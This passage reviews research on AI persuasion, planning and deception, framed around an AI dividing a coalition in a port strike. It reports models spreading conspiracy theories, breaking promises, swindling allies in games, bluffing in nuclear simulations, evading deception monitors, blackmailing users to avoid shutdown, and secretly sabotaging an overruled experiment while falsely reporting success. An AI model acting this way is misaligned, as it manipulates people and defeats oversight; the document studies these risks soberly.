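Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, designed a game called MindGames to test whether a persuader can use knowledge of another mind to plan. The persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of AI, the speed of its development and public trust in it. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target doesn't know four of them. Learning two of the missing facts would lead the target to choose the persuader's proposal, but learning all four would lead it to choose a different one. The persuader cannot lie, so it has to choose which facts to reveal, as the negotiator could have done in the port strike.

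The target was a simple program that always chose the proposal that best served its assigned preferences, given the information it had. It truthfully answered questions about its preferences and information, but disclosed nothing unless asked. The persuader could see both from the start in the "revealed" version, but had to ask about them in the "hidden" version. A persuader that revealed facts at random would succeed at most 7.5% of the time.

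The 124 human participants won 29% of hidden games and 22% of revealed ones. OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first models trained to reason at length, won 78% of revealed games but did no better than chance in hidden ones. It was very good at choosing which facts to disclose when it knew the target's state of mind, but often failed to ask the questions it needed to find this out. People asked about everything they needed to know in about 40% of games, while the models did so in no more than 23%.

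Further trials suggest that this was partly habit. A hint that asking questions might help did not make o1-preview win more often. But it won 60% of hidden games after seeing an example of a successful one, and 80% when it had to choose explicitly on each turn between asking and disclosing. These percentages are rough, because each variant had only 20 games, but they indicate that the model could do much of the task when pushed to gather information first. A human strategist could provide that push.

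A follow-up tested a newer model, o3, against the same program and then against people. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, report these success rates:

| Target | Version | People persuading | o3 persuading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Hidden | 29% | 6% |
| Program | Revealed | 22% | 65% |
| People playing an assigned role | Hidden | 34% | 51% |
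| People playing an assigned role | Revealed | 35% | 66% |
| People with their own views | Hidden | 37% | 43% |
| People with their own views | Revealed | 54% | 94% |

With human targets, o3 was at least as successful as human persuaders, even when it knew nothing about the target at the start. The samples were small, and o3's leads in the hidden versions were not statistically significant. o3 rarely asked human targets questions. It averaged 0.4 in the hidden role-playing games, and only 2% of those conversations would have persuaded the program. People volunteer information and respond to more than the strict logic of their preferences, so a persuader can do well without first working out what they think.

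This result weakens the idea that an AI must read people accurately before it can influence them. It may apply less to an AI trying to split a coalition, because experienced negotiators are guarded and may be more like the program than like a talkative volunteer. They are also harder to read than the program, which answered every question honestly. Neither study covers a model released after April 2025, so current models may not share o3's failure to ask questions.

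Another way to test planning is to have models play repeatedly against an opponent whose strategy they must discover. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used two such games. In the first, the player was an employee who chose whether to work or shirk, while the employer, an algorithm that adapted to the employee's expectations, chose whether to inspect. GPT-5 earned about as much as the human players over 150 rounds. Some older models did much worse, but improved when the researchers told them to predict the employer's move before choosing their own.

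The second game was rock-paper-scissors against algorithms that reasoned to different depths. The simplest did not reason about the other player, while the most sophisticated accounted for the player's reasoning about it. GPT-5 outscored people against all of them. As the algorithms became more sophisticated, people's scores fell slightly and GPT-5's rose. People had only three seconds for each move, which gave GPT-5 an advantage. Even so, GPT-5 had to infer its opponents' methods from their behaviour, so it is unlikely to be generally incapable of learning about others through interaction. However, the algorithms had a simple, known aim and a fixed way of pursuing it, and political opponents usually have neither.

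### Forecasting how people will choose

People may act out of loyalty, resentment or habit as well as belief. Researchers who want cheap substitutes for human subjects have asked whether a model can reproduce people's responses in experiments. In 2025, Kolluri and colleagues trained a model on responses from past social-science experiments. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, reports that the trained model's answers matched the distribution of human responses 36% better than those of the same model without this training, and 15% better than those of GPT-4o. These are relative gains, so they don't show how accurate the forecasts were. They suggest that data on people's actual responses can teach a model something its general training did not.

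Teo focuses on strategic games and reviews fifteen comparisons of language models with people. Models usually divided money more evenly and cooperated more than people did. In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time and people 37%. Models did worse than people in a game where two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. They played more logically than people in the "beauty contest", in which everyone picks a number and whoever comes closest to a set fraction of the average, such as two thirds, wins. Players who all reason perfectly will pick the lowest number, but people generally pick higher ones, so a player who expects perfect reasoning from everyone else will lose.

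Teo suggests the differences arise because models reproduce textbook solutions from their training data, while people depart from them because their time and attention are limited. This explanation fits the beauty contest but not the prisoner's dilemma, where the textbook solution is to betray the other player and GPT-3.5 followed it less closely than people did. The review is also a rough guide to current systems because it relies largely on abstracts, two of the fifteen studies had no human players, and many tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

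A model that cooperates too readily may still predict correctly that people cooperate less. The review is evidence against using a model's own choices to predict human ones, but it does not test the model's predictions. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason for caution. In its repeated games, models cooperated to different degrees in English and Vietnamese, and the wording sometimes mattered as much as which model was playing.

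People's behavior is also harder to predict if they know they are dealing with an AI. One of the studies in Teo's review found that people in a beauty contest game chose significantly lower numbers against language models than against other people, apparently because they expected the models to reason further. An AI that had learned about people only from how they treat one another would not predict this difference.

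### From individuals to factions

None of these experiments required a model to predict what a party, a union or a government would do. The closest work includes crisis simulations, in which a model reasons about an opposing state, and the use of a predictive model to choose questions that divide a group. The results on individuals are relevant, but a faction is harder to predict for several reasons.

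Members of a faction may disagree with each other. The average opinion of a thousand members is often easier to predict than the opinion of one, because individual quirks tend to cancel out. But someone trying to divide a union needs to find the minority who might leave, and an accurate average will not identify them. A model that simulates the members may also make them too alike. In an experimental market that Teo includes in his review, language models varied less in their behavior than people did. If the same happens when a model simulates a faction, it will miss some of the disagreements that someone could exploit to divide it.

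Leaders and their members often want different things. Suppose Amir would accept a modest pay offer because he fears the strike fund will run out, while most dockers want to hold out. Whether the union settles depends on whether he can sign an agreement himself. If he has to win a ballot, it also depends on what he thinks the members will accept and whether they still trust him. A HOPTOM question about what "the dockers" believe would treat them as one person, and MindGames had a single target who decided alone.

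Factions also hide their aims. A party that says it wants a compromise may want the talks to fail so that it can blame its rival. HOPTOM's stories include lies and misunderstandings, but the narrator tells the reader about them. The benchmark leaves out uncertainty, degrees of trust and beliefs that the reader must infer from indirect clues, and rival factions have to work mostly with these. Sohail and colleagues' games did require inference from behaviour, but every opponent was openly trying to score points.

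An AI studying a real faction would have more evidence than the models in these tests had. Large factions leave long records of speeches, votes, leaked messages and past betrayals, and an AI could read far more of them than a human adviser. Researchers could test this directly by giving models a party's public record up to a certain date and asking which members will break ranks at the next contested vote. The vote would have to take place after the models' training data ended, and experienced political journalists could forecast it too for comparison.

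## Changing minds in conversation

In the MindGames follow-up, o3 was at least as persuasive as people, even though it asked its human targets almost nothing. Much larger experiments on political persuasion suggest this can work because language models change opinions mainly by supplying a lot of information quickly, and learning more about the listener usually adds little.

### How researchers measure persuasion

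In a typical experiment, people first rate how far they agree with a statement, such as "The UK should keep the monarchy", on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then assigns each person at random to a persuasive conversation or to a control group, and afterwards everyone rates the statement again. Suppose both groups start with an average of 40, the persuasion group ends at 52 and the control group at 42. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two final averages, 10 percentage points.

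Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, apart from chance differences. The control group is necessary because people's answers change even when nobody argues with them. Someone who gives an extreme answer without much thought will often give a milder one the second time. In some experiments the control group also chats with an AI, but about a neutral subject, so the effect can't come just from having talked to one.

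An average effect is a poor guide to how many people changed sides. An effect of 10 percentage points could mean that everyone moved slightly or that a few people reversed their views. The difference would matter a great deal to someone trying to swing a strike ballot.

### What makes a model persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 707 British political issues. The study later appeared in *Science*. Several of the researchers work for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems. More than 42,000 people took part, according to Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*. The often-cited figure of about 77,000 counts responses, because many people took part more than once.

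The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinions by around 10 percentage points. Talking to a model was 41 to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message written by the same model. A month later, 36 to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

Bigger models were only modestly more persuasive. When the researchers gave models of different sizes the same conversational training, each tenfold increase in the computing power behind a model added 1.8 percentage points. Among models that companies had trained by their own methods, size did not reliably predict persuasiveness. Two versions of GPT-4o, apparently of the same size, differed by 3.5 percentage points, slightly more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

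The two versions differed in their post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Hackenburg and colleagues also tried post-training for persuasion itself. They used some 56,000 earlier conversations to train a model to predict how far a reply would shift the listener's opinion. In new conversations, the persuading model wrote at least twelve possible replies at each turn, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small, freely available Llama model from about 6 to 9 pp, which matched the older version of GPT-4o. The method added only 0.6 pp on average to the companies' own models. Even so, a party or clique with a modest budget could build a model about as persuasive as a leading commercial model of 2024, without that commercial model's safeguards.

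The researchers also compared eight sets of instructions. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 pp, compared with 8.3 pp for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques that depend on paying attention to the particular person did worse than the simple instruction: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's experiences.

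The number of factual claims in a conversation, which the researchers call information density, predicted much of this pattern. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 percentage points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all experimental conditions, and 75% among the companies' own models.

Asking for more facts does not always make models more persuasive, though. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave newer models the same fact-heavy instruction in an experiment with 12,988 Americans. The instruction made the Claude, Gemini and Grok models slightly more persuasive but reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17 to 13 pp. Across all four, it made no clear difference. The models were still more persuasive than professional campaign material. Conversations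 with them raised the share of people who supported cheaper in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20 pp, compared with 13.5 pp for a campaign video.

### Why knowing the listener added little

Hackenburg and colleagues tested personalisation in three ways. In the simplest, they gave the model the person's initial rating and a written explanation of it. In the other two, they trained models on such material together with nine facts about each person, such as age and party. Personalisation increased persuasion by 0.4 percentage points on average, and no method increased it by more than 1 point.

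Other results are more mixed. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4 beat human debaters when it had demographic information about the person it was talking to, and large studies that found little benefit from such targeting. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals raised more for charity than generic ones in one of two experiments. Appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person consistently raised less than generic ones, so an outsider who misjudges a faction may persuade it less effectively than one who uses a generic appeal.

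These studies mostly gave models the targets' demographics and stated opinions. In MindGames, knowing what the target wanted and which facts the target lacked helped o3 far more, probably because the persuader had to choose which facts to reveal. A model can make up for a poor understanding of its target by saying more only where the extra arguments do no harm. In an ordinary policy debate, for example, it can list every argument for its side, and one of them may work.

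### Models against skilled human persuaders

The 2025 study compared models mostly with one another. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with human persuaders in four experiments. Across 18,978 text conversations, they tried to persuade 6,923 people who did not know whether their partner was human. The first three experiments covered ten British policy questions, and the models received the fact-heavy instruction from the earlier study. The table shows each human group's persuasive effect compared with a neutral chat, and the models' lead over that group.

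| Human persuaders | Number of persuaders | Effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The first experiment gave the human side several advantages. The tournament had started with 1,154 people. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the policy questions themselves and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The best persuaders in each group could win £1,000. The models still did better on all ten questions. Across the first two experiments, no individual human persuader's estimated ability exceeded the AI average.

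In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned for about eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their own conversations had moved the listener, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by 1 pp, too little to distinguish from chance. The gap between them and the AI in the same experiment narrowed from 6.0 to 4.1 pp.

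Debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI had produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers made the AI write only about 51 words per message and take about 92 seconds to reply, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points. In Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of AI Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg describes slowing and shortening the AI's replies as a safeguard that AI companies and regulators could put into practice.

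This is good evidence that the AI's lead depends on how much it can write, but weaker evidence that facts alone are responsible. Slowing the AI cut its claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and people reported learning less and finding its arguments weaker. But they also felt less understood and enjoyed the conversation less, though these ratings fell only about half as far. The coached debaters' gain of 1.6 claims implies that they made four to five per conversation. The slowed AI made more than twice as many and did no better, so the debaters must have done something else that worked.

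The third experiment tested professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. They did worse than the debaters, possibly because a canvasser's manner at the door is hard to convey in writing.

In the fourth, 18 canvassers and Claude Opus 4.6 asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000. The model's instructions were to explain what a donation would achieve. According to the paper's current version, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. In the first version, the figures were 17.2 and 6.4 pence. People also rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers, so its advantage may not have come from information alone.

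In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, typically ten months after the first two experiments and about five months after the others. The changes in opinion had shrunk substantially, whether a person or an AI had caused them, and the researchers detected no effect on a new donation. All the persuaders were strangers to the people they wrote to. A colleague of twenty years might be much more persuasive than a debater, and people in a faction hear from such colleagues all the time.

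An AI's influence can also weaken as people get to know it. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, had persuaders try to steer people towards right or wrong answers in a ten-question quiz, with money at stake for both sides. When the assigned answer was wrong, quiz takers chose it 46% of the time if the persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 35% if it was a human. Claude's influence declined over the course of the quiz, but the human persuaders' did not. Someone trying to divide a coalition may need to convince the same people many times, even after they have seen earlier warnings turn out to be false.

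### From opinions to actions

A faction splits when its members act differently, by voting against their leaders or breaking a strike. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured action by asking 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Conversations with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

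The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. In the second experiment, the fact-heavy instruction was among the best for changing opinions but the worst of eight for signatures, at 16.2 percentage points (pp). An instruction that let the model combine all the techniques did best for signatures, at 23.7 pp. The large gains from information in the other studies may therefore overstate how much information helps get people to act.

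Opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the cause, while the extra petition signatures came mostly from people who did. This suggests that an AI might find it easier to get a coalition's existing dissenters to act than to turn loyal members into dissenters. But signing a petition carries little risk, whereas a docker who crosses a picket line may lose friends.

### Persuading people of things that are false

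An outsider may need to spread a false belief, such as that an ally has secretly settled. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether false beliefs are harder to instil than to correct. In four studies, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to a model instructed to argue for or against it. An automated check rated 91% of the theories as false. The table shows the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

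| Model | Told to argue for the theory | Told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

There was no control conversation, because earlier work had found almost no change among people who discussed something unrelated. In the first two studies, the models on average raised belief about as effectively as they lowered it. In the first study, though, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. False arguments more often left people thinking the theory might have some truth to it. That may be enough for an outsider who only needs allies to suspect each other.

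Instructing the model to be accurate cut the harmful effect by roughly two-thirds and left the beneficial one almost intact. Part of the reduction came from conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory, and often ended up arguing against it. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% as large as the standard model's. It persuaded people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. In the port strike, a model could follow the same instruction by truthfully telling the dockers that the crane drivers had held private talks, but not that the talks came to nothing.

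GPT-5.2 argued for the theory in only 21% of the conversations in which it was supposed to, and belief fell by 14 points on average. The other new models, Claude, Gemini and Grok, nearly always did so when they were supposed to. Their makers could presumably have prevented this, since GPT-5.2 was just as able to hold a conversation.

The damage was limited in two ways. When a second AI conversation corrected the false claims straight afterwards, belief in the theory fell below its starting point. People were also reluctant to pass on their new beliefs. No model produced a statistically significant rise in the share of people willing to post in favour of a theory, while conversations against the theories cut that share by 24 percentage points. A rumour that faction members believe privately but don't repeat will spread slowly, though it could still affect how they vote in a secret ballot.

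Warning people in advance also helps. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some of their 3,208 participants that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present only one side. This warning roughly halved the change in participants' political opinions. Also telling them which side the AI would take made no clear difference. Coalition members who already expect tricks from their opponent may be about as well prepared, if they realise the opponent is behind the message.

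### From changing minds to dividing a coalition

These experiments measured opinions about policies, charities and conspiracy theories, and none tried to turn one group against another. A coalition depends largely on what its members expect from each other. If an AI could shift those expectations by as much as it usually shifts opinions, it would be dangerous to a shaky coalition and much less so to a solid one. In the stag hunt with a bribe of 1, for example, faction A resists the outsider only if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to resist too. Lowering that estimate by 10 pp would make A give in if it started at 55%, but not if it started at 80%.

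Making many claims would probably also work less well on trust between allies than on views about policy. A model can draw on thousands of published facts about immigration or the state pension, but very few about what Bella said to the port company last Tuesday. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that models become less accurate as they make more claims because they run out of reliable facts. On a question like this, they would run out almost immediately. Amir could also ask Bella whether the story was true.

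What an outsider does know about two allies will often include some facts that would weaken the alliance and others that would strengthen it. A full account of the private talks might reassure the dockers by showing that the crane drivers turned the company down. The outsider then has to choose what to reveal and to whom, as in MindGames, so insight into the listener becomes valuable again. Tailoring the message to someone's age or political party would help little with that choice.

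How factions communicate also matters. Leaders who negotiate in person or through a human go-between take in information at human speed, and at that speed the AI only tied with the coached debaters. But one AI system can hold thousands of such conversations at once, while few organisations could hire even fifty elite debaters. It is less certain whether members would listen to it. Participants in these studies were paid to listen, and *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports much weaker results from a covert attempt in the field.

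## Lying and breaking promises, with and without instructions

In the conspiracy-theory experiments, researchers told the models which side to argue, so the results don't show how readily models deceive by choice. Other studies have examined that question in settings ranging from games that reward lying to office tasks in which nobody mentioned lying. A lie that no rule or instruction called for is much stronger evidence of a model's tendencies than a lie in a bluffing game.

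### How researchers identify a lie

To show that a language model deceived someone, a researcher needs evidence that it had better information and that the falsehood served some aim. A false statement alone isn't enough, because models also make honest mistakes and sometimes invent facts for no apparent reason. Researchers usually compare what the model wrote in private, what it told others and what it then did.

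Suppose a model negotiates for the crane drivers in the port strike, and the dockers want to know how long their allies will hold out.

| What researchers compare | What would suggest a lie | How the comparison can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Message and later action | The model promises to hold out until Friday and settles on Wednesday. | It may have meant the promise and changed its mind after a better offer. |
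| Private reasoning and message | Its notes plan a settlement on Wednesday, but it tells the dockers Friday. | There may be no such notes, or they may not reflect what produced the message. |
| Message and known facts | It says the company has made no offer, though the offer is in its files. | It may have overlooked the file. If it simply keeps quiet about the offer, there is no false message to find. |

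A model's private reasoning isn't a reliable record of how it reached its decision, even though it looks like the most direct evidence of intent. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) therefore treat this reasoning with caution, and also consider what alternatives the model had and how its behaviour changes in similar runs.

Shi (2026), in *The Structure of Deception*, a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, tested four ways of monitoring models and found that each missed some kind of deception:

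- Reading a model's reasoning missed promises that it broke without mentioning them.
- Asking models how much they trusted each other failed because exploited models came to trust the ones exploiting them.
- Reading private plans missed falsehoods that a model made up only while writing its message.
- Checking messages for falsehoods missed models that planned to withhold something and then sent no message.

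Each method relied on a single piece of a model's writing. Shi had more success comparing behaviour with an outside reference point, such as a public promise or a record of what the model had observed.

Existing tests also concentrate on whether models make things up. All 50 benchmarks that Shi reviewed test for this, but only 18% test whether models withhold information, and fewer than 6% cover statements that are true but misleading, which can divide allies as well as lies can.

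### Games that reward deception

*LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) introduces a game in which models choose for themselves whether to deceive. Five players carry out three missions. Before each mission, every player secretly chooses to be a cooperator, who earns points by helping the mission and exposing saboteurs, or a defector, who earns points by sabotaging it unnoticed. The players take turns playing cards, discuss what happened and vote on whether to continue. Finally, the cooperators can accuse someone. The researchers set the points so that defectors could expect to score higher, to compensate for the risk of exposure.

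The game has ten settings, all with the same rules. In the hospital version, for example, cooperators treat patients in a fair order, while defectors secretly favour some of them. Across more than 1,000 games with twelve models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose to cooperate 95% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 20%. The other ten models ranged from 53% to 89%. All twelve date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates are a poor guide to current systems.

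Claude was the model least inclined to deceive, but when it did defect, it was the most successful saboteur, winning nearly half the time. Across the twelve models, those better at identifying defectors also tended to be better at sabotage, possibly because both depend on working out what the other players suspect.

Defectors rarely told outright lies, which made up no more than 9% of any model's successful deceptive statements. The researchers had GPT-4o sort these statements into types, and human reviewers largely agreed with its labels on 100 cases. Most models swayed the discussion in subtler ways, but Claude responded to suspicion by accusing someone else in half of its deceptive statements, and two Gemma models did so in all of theirs. This tactic is the closest LieCraft comes to divide and rule, because it turns cooperators against one another.

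Olson and colleagues also tested versions of the freely available models that no longer refuse harmful requests. The altered DeepSeek and Gemma models defected much more often, while the Llama and Qwen models changed less. The altered models used more direct lies and were worse at achieving their goals. Removing a model's safeguards may therefore make it more likely to lie but worse at it, at least with models of that generation.

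In the first of Shi's experiments on promises, nine models played six one-off games. In one game, diners split the bill equally, so each can gain by ordering the expensive dish at the others' expense. Shi told each model what it and the other players had publicly promised to do, then let it choose in private. The models broke their promises 56.6% of the time. When they could gain by breaking a promise without harming the group, they did so 73% of the time, compared with 38% when the group would lose.

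However, the models had not made these promises themselves. Shi assigned them so that every model would face the same choices, and a model may not treat a promise that someone else wrote for it as binding. In most of the 20,428 cases where a model broke a promise, its reasoning either left out the promise or mentioned it without acknowledging the breach. GPT-5 mini's reasoning left it out 83% of the time. According to Shi, the models mostly chose the option with the highest payoff without considering the promise. Another player who relied on the promise would still lose out, but these breaches are weak evidence of intent to deceive.

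The results changed when models made their own promises in a second experiment. Groups of five played the same six games for ten rounds. Each model wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. The same model could keep nearly all its promises in one game and break nearly all of them in another, so its record in one setting is a poor guide to its honesty elsewhere. In the games with the most broken promises, models had planned over 96% of the breaches before making their announcements.

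Shi also mixed models from different companies. Some treated announcements as commitments and others treated them as empty talk, which let some models exploit others. In the restaurant game, for instance, a Llama model did worse than the GPT or Claude models around it. The gap didn't close over the ten rounds, and the exploited models reported growing trust in the models exploiting them. The gap widened when the exploited models heard the others' announcements first. These were all language models, though, and people might notice sooner that they were being exploited.

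A longer game gives a deceiver more time to build trust before betraying it. In So Long Sucker, which John Nash and three other game theorists designed in 1950, four players trade and capture chips, and nobody can win without eventually betraying an ally. In January 2026, one person reported on a forum how Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 32B had played it over 162 games and 15,736 decisions.

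The ranking reversed in longer games. With three chips per player and about 17 turns, GPT-OSS won 67% of games and Gemini won 9%. With seven chips and about 54 turns, GPT-OSS won 10% and Gemini 90%. If this holds more widely, short tests will underestimate the models that are best at sustained manipulation.

Gemini often won by inventing an institution, an "alliance bank" where it offered to hold its allies' chips. It promised to return the chips later, then declared the bank closed and kept them. It often avoided saying anything strictly false. A bank sounds neutral, so allies may feel that they are following a procedure rather than trusting a rival. Human swindlers use the same trick, and so could a go-between who offered to hold two factions' strike funds.

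The models had a private channel for their thoughts during the game, and the author found 107 cases in which a model's private thoughts contradicted what it told the others. GPT-OSS never used the channel in 146 games, so this measure could not show whether it was lying or just producing plausible promises.

When four copies of Gemini played each other, the bank disappeared. They agreed to take turns fairly, and each won about a quarter of the games. The author concluded that Gemini exploits weaker players and cooperates with equals. But copies of one model tend to make the same proposals, so they may have agreed easily without judging each other's strength.

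This is a single author's forum report, and the opposition was weak. A reader who tried the game found that Kimi kept losing track of who held which chips and claimed that players had been eliminated when they hadn't. Gemini's 90% therefore shows that it could outwit three weaker models over a long game. It's much less clear how Gemini would do against attentive people. Rules that reward betrayal also don't always produce it, since some models refuse to betray their allies in the board game Diplomacy.

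### When deception is optional

In the card game Coup, players can either play honestly or claim to hold cards they don't have. Imran ran 53 games with six models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, and all six bluffed at times. The prompt told the models they could bluff, so the result mainly shows that they will lie when lying is allowed and helps them.

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran a larger test of optional deception. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. Some scenarios had a deadline and others were open-ended.

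On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, sent a public signal and privately chose an action. Its options ran from surrender through conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war. The signal did not have to match the action, so comparing the two shows how often a model did what it said it would. The table excludes games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Signals that matched actions | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
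|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72–75% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72–75% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

When the stakes were low, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time. Once a crisis approached or crossed the nuclear threshold, it went further than it had announced in 60 to 70% of its actions. Its private reasoning suggests that this was deliberate. In one passage from *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), Claude wrote that its rival would "likely expect continued restraint based on my previous responses", and that a sudden escalation would exploit this mistake.

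Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually signalled restraint and acted accordingly, and its rivals learned that they could coerce it. With a deadline, it escalated sharply and surprised them. In one game, it announced a nuclear escalation on turn 18 but took only conventional action. On turn 19 it announced a large nuclear campaign and carried it out. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack because it expected another bluff, so GPT-5.2 benefited from its earlier bluff even though its final signal was honest.

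A rule that occasionally made nuclear actions more severe by accident then turned this strike into all-out nuclear war, as also happened in one other game. Only Gemini chose all-out nuclear war deliberately, and it did so once. Gemini went further than it had signaled at every level and described its unpredictability as a tool. Its rivals rated it "not credible" 21% of the time, compared with 8% for Claude.

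The gap between signal and action is an imperfect measure of deception here. According to the detailed rules, each side saw the other's signal only after both had acted, though another passage implies that they saw it beforehand. If the detailed rules are right, a false signal couldn't mislead the rival about the current turn and could only affect the sender's reputation. Asking for a signal and an action separately also draws attention to the possibility of a mismatch.

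Payne considers the objection that his prompts primed the models to behave like Cold War leaders. One of the leaders they played was described as "unpredictable" and "cunning". He replies that every model played both sides and kept its own style on each. This is good evidence that the differences between models don't come from the roles. It is weaker evidence about the overall amount of deception, because the prompts encouraged all three models to think like Cold War strategists.

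Threats didn't work well in these games. After a nuclear threat or strike, the other side de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model made even a minimal concession, although several were among the options. Human leaders might be easier to intimidate. The games also had only two players, so nobody could win over a third party or break up an alliance.

Shi's final experiment removed the scoring and the formal promises. Four copies of GPT-5.4 gathered food and water for a shared settlement and could send each other public or private messages. The prompts didn't mention deception, honesty or strategy. Shi varied the agents' goals and ran 50 ten-round trials of each version.

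| Agents' goals | Messages that were deceptive | Turns with planned deception |
|---|---|---|
| All shared the same aim | 28.7% | 4.8% |
| Mixed | 19.3% | 10.2% |
| All competed | 21.7% | 24.7% |

Agents that shared an aim had the least reason to deceive, yet a larger share of their messages was counted as deceptive than in any other group. Shi compared each message with a record of what the agent had found, a method that can't reliably distinguish a lie from a claim made up carelessly. Many of these messages were probably not attempts to mislead anyone. Made-up claims became two to seven times as common between the first round and the last, as supplies ran down.

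The figures for planned deception make more sense, because they rise with competition. Agents mostly deceived by staying silent, and sent no deceptive message in 61 to 93% of the turns in which they planned to deceive. An agent that finds water can keep it by telling nobody, without a lie to defend.

Among the competing agents, 44% of private messages were deceptive, compared with 16% of public ones. Someone trying to divide a coalition would also want to talk to its members separately, since a false claim is harder to keep up when they all hear it and can compare it with what they know.

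### When nobody asked for it

In 2025, Anthropic reported experiments in which models from several companies, acting as agents in fictional workplaces, blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. Other scenarios involved corporate espionage and murder. These became the best-known examples of models using coercion for a purpose that nobody had given them. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in preventing blackmail in the original tests. That is encouraging, but a model can improve on a well-known test without becoming more trustworthy in situations unlike the test.

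Lynch and colleagues looked for new failures in the models of summer 2026. In one scenario, a model working as a research agent had objected to an experiment on another AI system, and its managers had overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and kept this secret in 11 of them. In the run the researchers describe in most detail, it disabled the key step of the experiment, reported that everything had gone well and confessed only when a manager asked direct questions.

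Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly in one of its 20 runs, and the other ten models never did so in 200 runs combined. Many of those ten interfered without permission but told the team, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in 13 of 20 runs. Open interference is a different kind of failure because people know about it and can correct it.

The researchers were looking for failures and adjusted the scenario to bring them out, especially in Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The rates therefore don't show how often this would happen in real use or allow a fair ranking of the models. Gemini 3.1 Pro said in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to show whether its suspicion affected its behavior.

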